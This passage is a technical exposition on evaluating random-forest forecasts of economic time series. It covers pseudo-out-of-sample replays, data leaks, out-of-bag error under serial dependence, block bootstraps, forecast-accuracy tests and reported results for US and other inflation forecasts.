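| Comparison | Wins for defaults | Wins for random start | Ties | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Several points near the defaults, speed | 18 | 15 | 15 | 0.364 |
| Several points near the defaults, final score | 10 | 12 | 26 | 0.738 |
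| Single default point, speed | 19 | 12 | 17 | 0.141 |
| Single default point, final score | 11 | 17 | 20 | 0.908 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. With only 22 to 33 comparisons left after the ties, the test could easily fail to detect a modest advantage, and the counts combine forests with two other methods that respond more to tuning. Starting close to the defaults gave better scores in the early trials on the one dataset that Villagrán Prieto and Garrido-Merchán examined in detail, but this advantage disappeared by the end of the search. Defaults are therefore most useful to someone who can run only a few trials.

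They used scikit-learn, but their forest "defaults" for numerical outcomes followed Breiman's recommendations. The forest considered one-third of the predictors at each split (mtry) and required at least five observations in each final group. A forest with scikit-learn's own settings would have considered every predictor at every split.

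## Out-of-sample evaluation with economic time series

A random split into training and test data is harmless for house prices, but with a time series it can leave a forest training on 1985 and 1987 to predict 1986, using information that no forecaster had in 1986. Economists therefore test forecasting methods in a pseudo-out-of-sample exercise, which makes forecasts for past dates using only data dated before each forecast was due.

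### Replaying history month by month

Suppose a researcher has monthly data from January 1960 to December 2017 and wants to know how well a forest would have forecast inflation from 1980 onward. The replay takes five steps:

1. Set the forecast origin, the last month of data that the forecaster may use, to December 1979, and choose a horizon of h months.
2. Build the training pairs, each of which matches one month's predictors with the outcome h months later. With a horizon of 12, the last usable pair has the predictors of December 1978, because the outcomes of all later pairs lie beyond the origin.
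3. Fit the forest to these pairs, feed it the predictors of December 1979 and record the forecast.
4. Move the origin forward by one month, refit and forecast again, until the data run out.
5. Compute the errors of the forest and the benchmark over the same months, and from them the forest's relative RMSE.

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues used these dates to compare machine-learning methods, which gave them 456 test months. Their training window always started in 1960 and grew from 240 months to 695. They chose an expanding window because flexible methods have a high variance and benefit from more data. A rolling window drops its oldest month whenever it adds a new one, which limits the damage from relationships that no longer hold. Beck and Wolf use a rolling window of 360 months. The horizon and the lags are subtracted from that total, so a 12-month forecast with four lags has 344 training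 pairs.

Refitting a forest every month takes little computing time, but tuning it every month takes a lot. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues chose new hyperparameters only every two years, arguing that two years of new observations would hardly change the best values. This argument is stronger for the later years, since 24 months are 10 percent of the first training sample and about 3 percent of the last.

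The exercise contains less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests. When the target is average growth over the next two years, consecutive monthly targets share 23 of their 24 months. The test period has 432 such targets but only 18 that do not overlap. macroforecast's *Replicating Goulet Coulombe et al. (2021)*, a documented rerun of a later forecasting study, puts the number of independent observations at about a dozen.

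### Direct, iterated and path-average forecasts

Researchers have three ways to forecast several months ahead. A direct forecast comes from a model fitted to that horizon alone. For a series that grows over time, such as industrial production Y, the target is usually the average growth rate over the whole period:

$$y^{(h)}_{t+h}=\frac1h\,\ln\frac{Y_{t+h}}{Y_t}$$

An iterated forecast runs a one-month model forward repeatedly, using each forecast as an input to the next. In an autoregression with one lag and no constant, the 12-month forecast is ρ¹²y_t. Iterating uses the data efficiently if the one-month model is right, but small errors compound. The 12-month forecast is 0.28 times the current value if ρ is estimated at 0.90, and 0.54 times if it is estimated at 0.95. Iterating a forest with 126 predictors would also require forecasts of all 126, so forest forecasts are nearly always direct.

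A path-average forecast uses h direct models, one for growth in each of the next h months, and averages their forecasts. With least squares, this average is almost the same as the forecast from a single direct model of average growth over the h months, because the fitted values are linear in the outcomes. A forest chooses new splits for each month ahead, so the two forecasts can differ a good deal.

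Beck and Wolf compared the two approaches for year-over-year inflation, using a forest that gives its trees unequal weights. The table shows the RMSE in percentage points.

| Inflation measure and approach | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US consumer prices, single model | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| US consumer prices, path average | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
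| Swiss core prices, single model | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Swiss core prices, path average | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

For the United States, the path-average approach has an advantage at short horizons because part of the target is already known. Year-over-year inflation one month from now contains 11 monthly price changes that have already happened. The path-average approach starts from the known price level and forecasts only the missing month, while the single model has to approximate the known part with tree splits. At 12 months no part of the target is known, and the advantage disappears. A researcher who compares a path-average forest with a single-model benchmark at short horizons would therefore mistake the gain from using known price changes exactly for forecasting skill.

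### Revisions, publication delays and other leaks

Statistical agencies revise their figures, so data dated before the forecast origin can still contain information that forecasters did not have at the time. The first official estimate for the fourth quarter of 2008 had US GDP falling at an annual rate of 3.8 percent, and later revisions put the fall at more than 8 percent. An evaluation that uses the latest vintage therefore gives a forest at the start of 2009 a much clearer picture of the slump than any forecaster had. Seasonal adjustment can introduce later information too, because agencies estimate seasonal patterns partly from later years.

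A real-time exercise avoids this by using the data vintage available at each forecast origin. The researcher must still decide whether to score the forecasts against the first published outcome or the latest one. Beck and Wolf use the March 2025 vintage throughout. They note that Medeiros and co-authors repeated their own inflation analysis with monthly vintages and reached much the same conclusions. This is reassuring for inflation, but less so for GDP and employment, which agencies revise more heavily than consumer prices.

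Publication delays cause a separate leak. The January 2018 file of FRED-MD ends in December 2017, so a forecaster must wait until partway through January for the December figures. A "one-month-ahead" forecast for January is then closer to an estimate of the current month. Some series are published even later, so the last rows of a real vintage have blanks that are filled in the finished panel. A researcher with only the finished panel can approximate the delays by lagging the slow series an extra month.

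Data preparation can also bring in later information. Many studies fill missing values, flag outliers, standardize predictors and extract factors before fitting a model. If they do this once for the full sample, every step uses data from after the forecast origin. The panel in the macroforecast rerun has 942 missing values, which an algorithm fills using eight factors estimated from the other series. macroforecast applies the algorithm only to data available at each origin and re-estimates it every 24 months to save time. Beck and Wolf similarly trim extreme inflation values within each training window and compute errors from the untrimmed figures. But they keep only the 111 of 127 series with a complete history up to 2025, which a forecaster in 1990 could not have identified, though this leak is probably small.

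### Tuning without touching the test data

In a simulated out-of-sample exercise, a researcher can tune the forest at each forecast origin using validation data from the months before it, so the test outcome doesn't influence the choice of settings.

The most recent months are the obvious validation data. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues used the last 25 percent of each training sample, which at the first origin is the five years from 1975 to 1979. For a 12-month horizon, the researcher should also drop the 11 training pairs just before the validation block, since their outcomes overlap with it. This method preserves time order and adapts to gradual change, but the researcher must judge every setting on a short period that may contain no recession.

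K-fold cross-validation uses the whole sample for validation. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues note that it is valid for time series only if the model's residuals are uncorrelated over time. Direct forecasts at long horizons violate this condition by construction. If months are assigned to folds at random, a held-out 12-month growth rate usually has a neighbor in the training folds that shares 11 of its 12 months. The validation error then favors settings that let the forest follow individual observations closely, such as a small node size. Using folds of consecutive months, with a gap around each, reduces the problem.

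In practice K-fold did better than this suggests. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues tuned their linear models in four ways, including five-fold cross-validation. Compared with the Bayesian information criterion, a full-sample rule that penalizes extra coefficients, validation on the latest block lowered the out-of-sample R-squared by about 1.4 points in the data-rich models and 1.3 points in the data-poor ones, while K-fold made no significant difference on average. Among the methods that researchers usually tune by cross-validation, which include forests, K-fold did at least as well as the latest block for nearly all variables and horizons. Most of the latest block's shortfall came during recessions, in forecasts of industrial production, unemployment and the interest-rate spread.

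These results do not show that the K-fold error accurately estimates the forecast error. Tuning only requires the error to rank the candidate settings correctly, which it can do even if it is far too low for every setting.

### Out-of-bag error when months resemble their neighbors

The OOB error requires no extra model fitting, but it behaves like leave-one-out cross-validation, and leaving out one month at a time is close to the worst choice for a time series. About 86 percent of the trees that omit a given month are trained on at least one of the two months next to it.

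A case with nothing to predict shows the size of the problem. Suppose monthly growth is pure noise and the target is its 12-month average, with variance σ². A fully grown tree that omits one month may well predict it with the outcome of the month next door, because neighboring months have similar predictors. The two outcomes share 11 of their 12 monthly shocks, so their correlation is 11/12, and the expected squared error is

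$$2\sigma^2\Big(1-\frac{11}{12}\Big)=\frac{\sigma^2}{6}$$

The tree appears to explain 83 percent of the variance of a variable that cannot be forecast. For a year entirely in the future, no past outcome shares shocks with the target, so the same tree's expected squared error is 2σ², 12 times as large. *Exploiting random projections and sparsity with random forests and gradient boosting methods* (2017) gives the usual remedy for dependent data, which is to train on the oldest observations and test on the newest.

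Another response is a block bootstrap, which draws blocks of consecutive observations for each tree, as the Macroeconomic Random Forest does. Goehry, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Random Forests for Time Series*, consider three versions:

- The non-overlapping version cuts the series into fixed blocks and draws among them.
- The moving version allows a block to start at any observation that leaves room for a full block.
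- The circular version joins the end of the series to its beginning, so that a block can start anywhere.

The choice between the moving and circular block bootstraps matters for forecasting. With 240 months and blocks of 12, the moving version has 229 possible blocks, and only one contains the latest month. If each tree draws 20 blocks, about 8 percent of the trees include that month, compared with 63 percent under the ordinary bootstrap. The circular version includes every month in about 64 percent of the trees. It is the safer choice because the latest observations are often the most informative about current conditions.

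A block bootstrap changes only which rows are drawn together for each tree. Goehry and colleagues point out that reversing the order of a bootstrap sample would produce the same tree, because splitting ignores dates. Each row also keeps its own lagged predictors, so the ordinary bootstrap preserves the link between today's data and the later outcome. With blocks, a tree may miss an entire recession, which makes trees less alike, and the omitted months come in longer runs, which makes the OOB error more realistic.

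Sampling in blocks of 12 months is still not enough to make out-of-bag error reliable at a 12-month horizon. An omitted outcome is free of overlap only if the tree's sample contains none of the 11 months on either side, so at least 23 consecutive months must be omitted. Block length is also a hyperparameter. Goehry and colleagues worked with electricity demand, for which a day of hourly readings is a natural block, but macroeconomic data offer no equally obvious choice. *Machine Learning Advances for Time Series Forecasting* (2020) includes the block bootstrap in its definition of a forest for time series.

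Zhang, Lu and Zheng (2025), in *A Simple and Effective Random Forest Modelling for Nonlinear Time Series Data*, argue that resampling in blocks can also fail when dependence lasts a long time. They instead grow every tree on the full series and multiply each observation's squared error by a random weight with a mean of 1. In their simulations, and in forecasts of daily COVID-19 cases in the United Kingdom, this forest had lower errors than the alternatives they tried.

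Their explanation, that the ordinary bootstrap destroys the dependence while random weights preserve it, is harder to accept. The number of times a month appears in a bootstrap sample is a random weight with a mean of 1. Growing a tree on that sample amounts to growing it on the full series with those counts as weights, so the ordinary bootstrap is nearly a special case of their method. If their weights are always positive, no tree omits any month, so the forest also loses its OOB error.

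Theoretical results are of limited help with these choices. In *Random forests for time-dependent processes*, Goehry (2020) proved that forests converge to the true relation when the data are stationary and only weakly dependent. Zhang and colleagues bound the gap between a fitted forest and its ideal counterpart by a quantity proportional to (log T)^{3/2}/√k, where T is the sample size and k is the node size. With 700 months, this expression falls below 1 only if k exceeds about 280, while the usual default is 5. Neither result covers a series with structural breaks.

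### An error in the benchmark

A mistake in any step of the replay changes the relative RMSE. The macroforecast developers documented the mistakes they made while trying to reproduce *Macroeconomic data transformations matter* (2021), in which Goulet Coulombe and the same three co-authors forecast ten monthly US series up to 24 months ahead. The article reports each method's RMSE relative to that of a factor model, which is an autoregression with a few factors added.

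In the first version of the rerun, the relative RMSEs differed from the published ones by an average of about 0.03 at the one-month horizon and 0.17 at 24 months. The main cause was the factor model, whose RMSE is the denominator of these ratios. The two studies also used different software, but this was not the main reason for the gap.

For direct forecasts, the code predicted the 24-month average change in unemployment from past values of that same average. Consecutive averages share 23 months, so the estimated coefficient was close to 1. The latest average available at the forecast origin covers the previous 24 months, so the model in effect predicted that the next two years would repeat the last two. The two periods turned out to be almost uncorrelated. The difference between two uncorrelated variables with the same standard deviation has a standard deviation √2 times as large. The target's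 standard deviation was 0.0712, which is roughly the RMSE of always predicting the mean. Multiplying it by √2 gives an RMSE of about 0.101, close to the faulty benchmark's 0.1016.

After the developers changed the code to use the latest monthly values, a second error appeared. The routine that chose columns for the factors skipped every column whose name marked it as a lag, and in this setting all the columns were marked that way. The factor model had silently become a plain autoregression, and the relative RMSE of the autoregression was exactly 1.000 for every series and horizon.

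| Benchmark for unemployment, 24 months ahead | RMSE | Relative RMSE of a method whose own RMSE is 0.0665 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original code | 0.1016 | 0.65 |
| After the first correction | 0.0726 | 0.92 |
| After both corrections | 0.0665 | 1.00 |
| Published article | 0.068 | 0.98 |

The faulty code would have made a method no better than the correct benchmark appear to cut the error by 35 percent. After both corrections, the difference from the published ratios no longer grew with the forecast horizon.

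Two other problems changed the ratios but not the forecasts. First, one predictor, a series on new orders for consumer goods, starts only in 1992. The evaluation code scored all methods on the months they had in common, so including forests that used this series shortened the test period for every method from 1980–2017 to 1992–2017, without any warning. Second, the rerun initially divided the RMSE of path-average forecasts by that of a path-average factor model, while the article divided it by that of the direct factor model. For housing starts at 24 months, switching to the article's convention raised the autoregression's relative RMSE from about 0.89 to about 1.57, compared with a published value of 1.48.

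Some of the rerun's results still differ from the article's. For industrial production one month ahead, the rerun's two forests had relative RMSEs of 0.985 and 0.984, compared with 0.94 and 0.93 in the article. macroforecast attributes this to differences between forest programs with the same settings. That explanation is a guess, because macroforecast names both R's randomForest and MATLAB's TreeBagger as the original program, and the exact data vintage is unknown.

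### Testing whether two forecasts differ in accuracy

Even a correct relative RMSE of 0.98 could be luck. The standard check comes from Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano, who proposed it in 1995. For each test month, take the difference between the squared errors of methods A and B, d_t = e²_{A,t} − e²_{B,t}. With P forecasts and an average difference d̄, the statistic is

$$DM=\frac{\bar d}{\hat\sigma_{LR}/\sqrt P},\qquad \sigma_{LR}^2=\gamma_0+2\sum_{k\ge1}\gamma_k$$

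where γ_k is the covariance between loss differences k months apart. If the two methods are equally accurate on average, the statistic is approximately standard normal in large samples, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5 percent level.

Suppose that 120 monthly forecasts have a mean loss difference of 0.06 and a long-run standard deviation σ_LR of 0.5. The standard error is 0.5/√120, or 0.0456, and the statistic is 0.06/0.0456, or about 1.31. If the two forecasting methods were equally accurate, a difference at least this large in either direction would arise about 19 percent of the time, so it is not significant at the 5 percent level. With the same mean difference and σ_LR, the researcher would need about 267 forecasts, or more than 22 years of monthly data, for the statistic to reach 1.96.

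The covariances can change the test's conclusion. If the ordinary standard deviation of the differences is 0.25 and their autocorrelations at successive lags are 0.6, 0.36 and so on, the long-run standard deviation is 0.5, twice as large. A researcher who ignored the correlation would get a statistic of 2.63 and report a clear difference in accuracy. Beck and Wolf allowed for autocorrelation when they compared their weighted forest with an ordinary one over six inflation measures and 12 horizons. For squared errors, 61 of the 72 p-values (85 percent) were below 0.1. The small-sample version of the test that is common in this literature would have put 97 percent below 0.1.

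Large differences in accuracy can also be statistically insignificant. macroforecast simulated 120 outcomes and two forecasts whose errors were independent, with standard deviations of 0.9 and 0.8. The better forecast's RMSE was 15 percent lower, but the test statistic was −1.64, with a p-value of 0.10. In the rerun for industrial production, with 455 forecasts, the p-values for the two forests against the factor model were 0.39 and 0.46.

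A different test applies when one model is a special case of the other, as an autoregression is of the same autoregression with factors added. If the factors are useless, the larger model still has to estimate their coefficients, which adds noise and raises its expected squared error. The Diebold–Mariano test then favors the smaller model. Todd Clark and Kenneth West proposed a correction in 2007. With ŷ₁ from the smaller model and ŷ₂ from the larger, they average

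$$f_t=e_{1,t}^2-\big[e_{2,t}^2-(\hat y_{1,t}-\hat y_{2,t})^2\big]=2\,(y_t-\hat y_{1,t})(\hat y_{2,t}-\hat y_{1,t})$$

and test whether the mean is above zero. The second form, which follows from a little algebra, makes the meaning clear. The larger model earns credit whenever it moves away from the smaller model's forecast in the right direction, even if it overshoots. If the smaller model forecasts 2, the larger forecasts 3 and the outcome is 2.4, the larger model has the bigger error, but f_t is 0.8. The test asks whether the extra predictors contain any information, which is a weaker claim than greater accuracy.

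The Clark–West test is usually the wrong test for a forest. A forest does not contain a linear autoregression as a special case, and Clark and West derived their correction for regressions. A forest without splits does predict the historical average, so that benchmark is nested in a loose sense, but the correction would still make a noisy forest look better than it is by crediting it for overshooting. The macroforecast pipeline runs the test by default alongside Diebold–Mariano, so researchers may get its results without choosing it.

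The test that Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White published in 2006 suits forests better. It compares forecasting methods rather than models, where a method includes the estimation window, the tuning rule and any default settings. The comparison includes estimation error, so the noise in a large model counts against it, as it does in actual forecasting. The methods can be nested or non-nested, linear or nonlinear. In its simplest form the statistic is the same as Diebold and Mariano's. A second form tests whether something known when the forecast is made, such as the level of financial stress, predicts which method will do better. This is worth testing for forests, since Goulet Coulombe and colleagues associate the gains from nonlinear methods with high uncertainty and financial stress.

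The test requires a training sample of limited length, such as a rolling window, because its theory requires estimation error to persist as the sample grows. Beck and Wolf's 360-month window meets this requirement, but the expanding window of Goulet Coulombe and colleagues does not. Researchers do not always follow the requirement. For example, Attolico (2025), in *Opening the Black Box*, applies the test to forecasts of Singapore's GDP from an expanding window.

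### Whether to hold data out at all

Some econometricians doubt that researchers should compare models by their out-of-sample performance. Atsushi Inoue and Lutz Kilian's *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability* (2005) disputes the common belief that out-of-sample tests protect against data mining. A researcher who tries many models and reports the one with the best out-of-sample record is also mining the data. When both kinds of test are adjusted for this search, out-of-sample tests are no better than in-sample tests at avoiding false findings, and they detect real predictability less often because they use less of the data.

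As a rough calculation of the loss, suppose a full-sample test would detect a useful predictor 80 percent of the time at the 5 percent level. With half the observations, the expected test statistic falls by a factor of √2, from 2.8 to about 2, and the test detects the predictor about half the time.

Diebold made a related complaint in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (2015). He and Mariano had designed their test to compare forecasts, such as those of two survey panels, whose origins the researcher may not know, but economists went on to use it mainly to compare models. To compare models, Diebold recommends full-sample tools, such as F-tests and information criteria, which use every observation and explicitly penalize complexity. He still sees a role for simulated out-of-sample forecasts in learning how methods performed in particular historical episodes. Peter Hansen and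 Allan Timmermann supported his argument in 2015 by showing that some out-of-sample test statistics are equivalent to combinations of ordinary in-sample ones.

The objection is persuasive for a comparison of two linear regressions, but much less so for a forest. Full-sample criteria need a parameter count or a likelihood, and a standard forest has neither. Its training fit cannot replace them because it is high even on pure noise, and its OOB error cannot replace them when neighboring months overlap.

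Structural change is a second reason to evaluate forecasts out of sample. A full-sample criterion measures how well one fitted relation describes the whole period. Out-of-sample evaluation measures how well a method would have coped with breaks as they came, which is closer to what a central bank wants to know. These tests still have less power than full-sample tests, though, so an insignificant result from a hundred forecasts is weak evidence that two methods are equally good. Inoue and Kilian's point about searching also applies.

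### Checking forecasts as they arrive

The tests above assume that the researcher fixed the test period in advance. Central banks and other regular forecasters check their models every month, and repeated checks make false alarms more likely. Someone who applies a 5 percent test at ten equally spaced points, and stops at the first rejection, will reject a true hypothesis about 19 percent of the time.

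*Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026) presents a method for continuously checking whether forecasts are calibrated, meaning that outcomes occur as often as the forecast probabilities imply. Each forecast is a full distribution for inflation, and the probability it gives to values below the actual outcome is a number z between 0 and 1. If the forecasts are calibrated, z is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range.

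The test bets against calibration with a running stake, called an e-value, that starts at 1. Before each outcome, the method estimates the density of z from past values, and it then multiplies the stake by the estimated density at the new z. Suppose past values have clustered around the middle, with density 6z(1 − z), which suggests that the forecast distributions are too wide. A new z of 0.5 multiplies the stake by 1.5, and a z of 0.05 multiplies it by 0.285. If the forecasts are calibrated, the expected multiplier is at most 1, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1 percent, however often the forecaster checks it. Twelve multipliers of 1.5 in a row would raise the stake to about 130.

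Grob and colleagues applied the test to monthly inflation forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland, using data up to April 2025. They trained on the first 40 percent of each sample, which left 470 months for evaluation in the United States but only 175 in the euro area. The methods included a distributional random forest, which uses a forest's weights on past outcomes to forecast a full distribution.

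For the United States, the forest's one-month-ahead forecast distributions were too wide, and the e-value against their calibration rose to the order of 10¹⁴. At longer horizons the e-values gave no evidence against calibration. An ordinary full-sample test still rejected it at three months (p = 0.016), but not at 12 months. The forest was less accurate than a simple autoregressive model one month ahead, with an RMSE of 0.59 points against 0.36, but more accurate 12 months ahead, with 1.34 points against 1.87.

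Tracking e-values over time can reveal problems that offset each other in a full-sample test. A dynamic factor model's one-month forecasts for the United States were too uncertain in the 1990s and too confident in the early 2000s. The full-sample test gave a p-value of 0.97, although the e-value had reached about 10,000 in the 1990s. Bayesian vector autoregressions, linear models of several series at once, failed most severely in the United States during the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, when their forecast distributions were far too narrow.

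The method loses power at longer horizons because the forecasts overlap. At a horizon of h months, Grob and colleagues split the forecasts into h separate sequences and average the highest stake that each has reached. At a 12-month horizon and the 1 percent level, that average must reach about 675 for them to reject the null hypothesis. In the euro area, each of the 12 sequences has fewer than 15 forecasts, so the lack of evidence against the forest there means little. The test also evaluates each model's forecasts separately, so a forest can pass it and still be less accurate than the benchmark.

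## How forests have performed in economic forecasting

Much of the random forest's reputation among macroeconomists comes from forecasts of US inflation. Economists had struggled for years to beat simple extrapolation. *Forecasting Inflation in a Data-Rich Environment* (Medeiros, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2021) reported that machine learning could do so consistently and that the forest did it best. Several later inflation studies start from the paper.

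### US inflation, 1990 to 2015

In the working-paper version, Medeiros and colleagues used 122 FRED-MD series from the January 2016 vintage to forecast the monthly change in consumer prices one to 12 months ahead, as well as inflation accumulated over the following 12 months. They made each forecast from a rolling window of past data, over a test period of 312 months.

Medeiros and colleagues compared the forest with three traditional benchmarks: an autoregression, a random walk that repeats the latest inflation rate, and an unobserved-components model that separates a slow-moving trend from temporary shocks whose size can change over time. The other rivals were mostly linear methods that can handle many predictors. They describe no tuning for the forest. Each tree used a block-bootstrap sample and kept splitting until its groups reached a preset minimum size. They give five observations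 as an example of this minimum.

The table shows each method's RMSE relative to that of the random walk, averaged over the 13 horizons.

| Method | 1990–2015 | 1990–2000 | 2001–2015 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random forest | 0.737 | 0.793 | 0.728 |
| Ridge regression | 0.762 | 0.826 | 0.751 |
| LASSO | 0.780 | 0.879 | 0.762 |
| Bagged linear regressions | 0.795 | 0.907 | 0.775 |
| Unobserved-components model | 0.815 | 0.879 | 0.805 |
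| Autoregression | 0.834 | 0.871 | 0.828 |
| Factor model | 0.835 | 0.970 | 0.810 |

Over the full period, the forest had the lowest RMSE at nine of the 13 horizons. Medeiros and colleagues put its improvement over the random walk at almost 30 percent.

That figure depends heavily on the benchmark, because a random walk is a poor forecast of monthly inflation. In the test period, the autocorrelation of monthly inflation was 0.42 at a lag of one month but averaged only about 0.01 at lags of two to 36 months. At those longer lags, the random walk has the same weakness as macroforecast's faulty unemployment benchmark, and always predicting the average would give a relative RMSE of about 1/√2, or 0.71. The forest's relative RMSE was 0.69 to 0.77 at horizons of two to 12 months, so it did about as well as a constant forecast equal to the test period's own average. Nobody knew that average in 1990,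 and the high inflation of the 1970s would have misled anyone who estimated it from past data. Much of the forest's gain over the random walk at these horizons may have come from predicting the right average level of inflation.

The forest's lead over the better rivals is smaller. Its average RMSE was about 12 percent below the autoregression's and 3 percent below ridge regression's. Medeiros and colleagues stress that the forest did especially well after 2000, when inflation was more volatile. It did so relative to the traditional benchmarks, but its lead over ridge regression was 4 percent in the 1990s and 3 percent afterward. They also tested whether any rival beat a given method across all horizons together. They found significant evidence of this for the traditional benchmarks and the factor model, but not for ridge regression (p = 0.40) or the LASSO (p = 0.73).

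For inflation accumulated over 12 months, which matters more to a central bank than the change in a single month, the forest's RMSE was 0.77 times that of the random walk. The best traditional benchmark was the unobserved-components model, with a ratio of 0.91. The autoregression did worse than the random walk, with a ratio of 1.22.

Medeiros and colleagues attribute the forest's success to both its variable selection and its ability to fit nonlinear relations. They tried to separate the two with hybrid methods. The first grows a small tree on each bootstrap sample, runs a linear regression on the variables that the tree split on, and averages the regressions. This keeps the forest's variable selection but makes the fit linear. The second selects variables with a version of the LASSO and grows a forest on them, which keeps the nonlinearity but changes how the variables are selected. Neither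 hybrid matched the forest, which suggests that neither variable selection nor nonlinearity alone explains its lead.

The hybrids had average relative RMSEs of 0.767 and 0.751, about 4 and 2 percent worse than the forest's 0.737, so Medeiros and colleagues conclude that both features matter. These gaps are small, though, and a ridge regression on all the variables did about as well as the first hybrid. The experiment is consistent with their explanation but gives little idea of how much each feature contributes.

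They also suggest where the nonlinearity might come from. The effect of employment on inflation may depend on how much slack the economy has, and interest rates behave differently near zero. Uncertainty could also matter, since firms that find it costly to reverse a decision respond less to news when the outlook is unclear. These mechanisms are plausible, but the forecasting exercise doesn't test them individually. Recessions, when such effects should be strongest, account for only 34 of the 312 test months. The forest's lead was larger in those months but not statistically significant.

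### Newer data and other countries

Naghi, O'Neill and Danielova Zaharieva (2024), in *The benefits of forecasting inflation with machine learning*, reproduced the main results and then made the test harder by adding many more machine-learning methods, extending the US sample to October 2022, and running the same exercise for Canada and the United Kingdom.

With the original data and methods, the forest again gave the most accurate forecasts. In the wider comparison, other methods were competitive with it and often more accurate. Its forecasts were disappointing during the pandemic and the high inflation of 2020 to 2022, when a stochastic volatility model and some versions of gradient boosting did better.

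A likely reason for the forest's trouble is that it averages outcomes from its training window, where a sustained surge in prices was rare. A model with stochastic volatility can respond to larger shocks by giving recent months more weight. The surge lasted only a small part of the sample, but that was when central banks most needed good forecasts.

Extending the sample was awkward because FRED-MD had changed. According to the *README for data and replication* that accompanies the article, each training window uses only the series still in the database at the end of that window. Naghi and colleagues took the values of discontinued series from the last vintage that included them. They also dropped two series on commercial paper, a form of short-term corporate debt, because of gaps in 2020. The British data cover 110 variables over 283 months and the Canadian data 114 variables over 494 months,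 compared with 753 months for the United States.

The replication reran the original methods, presumably with the original forest settings. The details of all settings are in a supplementary appendix. Some scripts take several days on a 120-core supercomputer, which helps explain why few researchers repeat such comparisons with many alternative settings.

*Inflation in Croatia* compares ten models with four sets of predictors, one of which includes Google search data, for periods before and after March 2020. No model was the most accurate throughout, although tree-based models did best under some conditions.

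### Which features of machine learning help

Most forecasting methods differ from one another in several ways, so a ranking is not enough to explain why the best one won. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues tried to isolate the effects of four features: nonlinearity, regularization (how a method limits overfitting), the tuning scheme, and the loss function that the fit minimizes.

They began with the autoregression and the factor model described earlier and changed one feature at a time, as in an experiment with treatments. To estimate the effect of a feature f, they took the models that differ only in that feature and ran the regression

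$$R^2_{t,h,v,m}=\alpha_f+\phi_{t,v,h}+u_{t,h,v,m}$$

The left side is an R-squared computed from the single squared error of model m's forecast of variable v at horizon h for month t. The term φ is a separate constant for each combination of month, variable and horizon, so a month that was hard for every model to forecast doesn't count against any one of them. The coefficient α_f is the average gain in out-of-sample R-squared from the feature. If nonlinear versions of a model reach 15 percent on average and linear versions 10 percent, α_f is 5 percentage points. For one variable and one horizon, testing whether α_f is zero amounts to a Diebold–Mariano test.

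| Feature | What they compared | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nonlinearity | Forests and kernel ridge regression against linear models | Large gains for all five variables, especially at long horizons |
| Regularization | LASSO, ridge regression and a mixture of the two against factors | No improvement over factors |
| Tuning scheme | K-fold cross-validation, validation on the latest data and information criteria | K-fold and the Bayesian criterion did best on average |
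| Loss function | Squared error against a loss that ignores small errors | The alternative was usually worse |

Kernel ridge regression, the other nonlinear method, is a penalized regression on a very large set of nonlinear transformations of the predictors. The estimated gain from nonlinearity therefore covers both methods together, and the gain from forests alone may be larger or smaller. Gains were large in periods of high uncertainty and financial stress, and also when housing bubbles burst. Using a large panel instead of only the outcome's own past also improved forecasts, more so at longer horizons. The results held for quarterly outcomes and for a Canadian panel.

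Goulet Coulombe and colleagues tuned their nonlinear methods, including random forests, by cross-validation instead of using default settings, so the gain they found from nonlinearity is for tuned methods.

They recommend summarizing the panel in a few factors and then applying a nonlinear method to the factors. This is hard to reconcile with the inflation results of Medeiros and colleagues, whose factor models did no better than an autoregression and whose forest made almost no use of factors when it could split on them. Part of the difference is probably that Medeiros and colleagues forecast only inflation, while the experiment averages over five variables, including industrial production and unemployment, which tend to move with the whole economy. The factors may summarize the business cycle better than they summarize price pressure.

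### Giving the trees unequal weights

Beck and Wolf applied a variant called the hedged random forest, which grows the same trees as a standard forest but, instead of weighting them equally, chooses weights that reduce the expected squared error. If e is the list of the trees' forecast errors, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the weights w solve

$$\min_w\;(w'\hat\mu)^2+w'\hat\Sigma w\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_j w_j=1,\quad\sum_j|w_j|\le 2$$

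The first term is the squared bias of the weighted forecast, and the second is its error variance. The hats mark estimates. The last constraint allows negative weights but keeps their total from falling below −0.5.

Giving some trees negative weights can reduce forecast error. Suppose two trees are unbiased, their errors have standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, and the correlation between the errors is 0.8. Averaging the trees equally gives an error variance of 1.41, which is higher than the better tree's variance of 1. The best weights are about 1.24 and −0.24, which give a variance of 0.95. When both trees miss in the same direction, the second usually misses by more, so subtracting some of its forecast removes part of the shared error.

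Estimating μ and Σ for hundreds of trees from 30 years of data is difficult. Beck and Wolf use each tree's errors on the training sample and give each month 15 percent less weight than the month after it, so the latest 12 months receive about 86 percent of the total weight. They stabilize the covariance matrix by shrinking it toward a simpler one.

Their test covers six inflation measures at horizons of 1 to 12 months, from January 1990 to March 2025, with the 464 predictors and the 360-month rolling window described earlier. Each ratio below is the hedged forest's RMSE divided by the standard forest's. In the last column, the estimates of μ and Σ weight every past month equally.

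| Inflation measure | 1 month | 12 months | Mean, recent months weighted more | Mean, months weighted equally |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US consumer prices | 0.993 | 0.963 | 0.966 | 0.986 |
| US consumer prices, core | 0.983 | 0.924 | 0.940 | 1.007 |
| US consumption deflator | 0.995 | 0.959 | 0.958 | 0.986 |
| US consumption deflator, core | 0.972 | 0.937 | 0.950 | 1.004 |
| Swiss consumer prices | 0.990 | 0.950 | 0.968 | 1.027 |
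| Swiss consumer prices, core | 0.958 | 0.901 | 0.918 | 0.990 |

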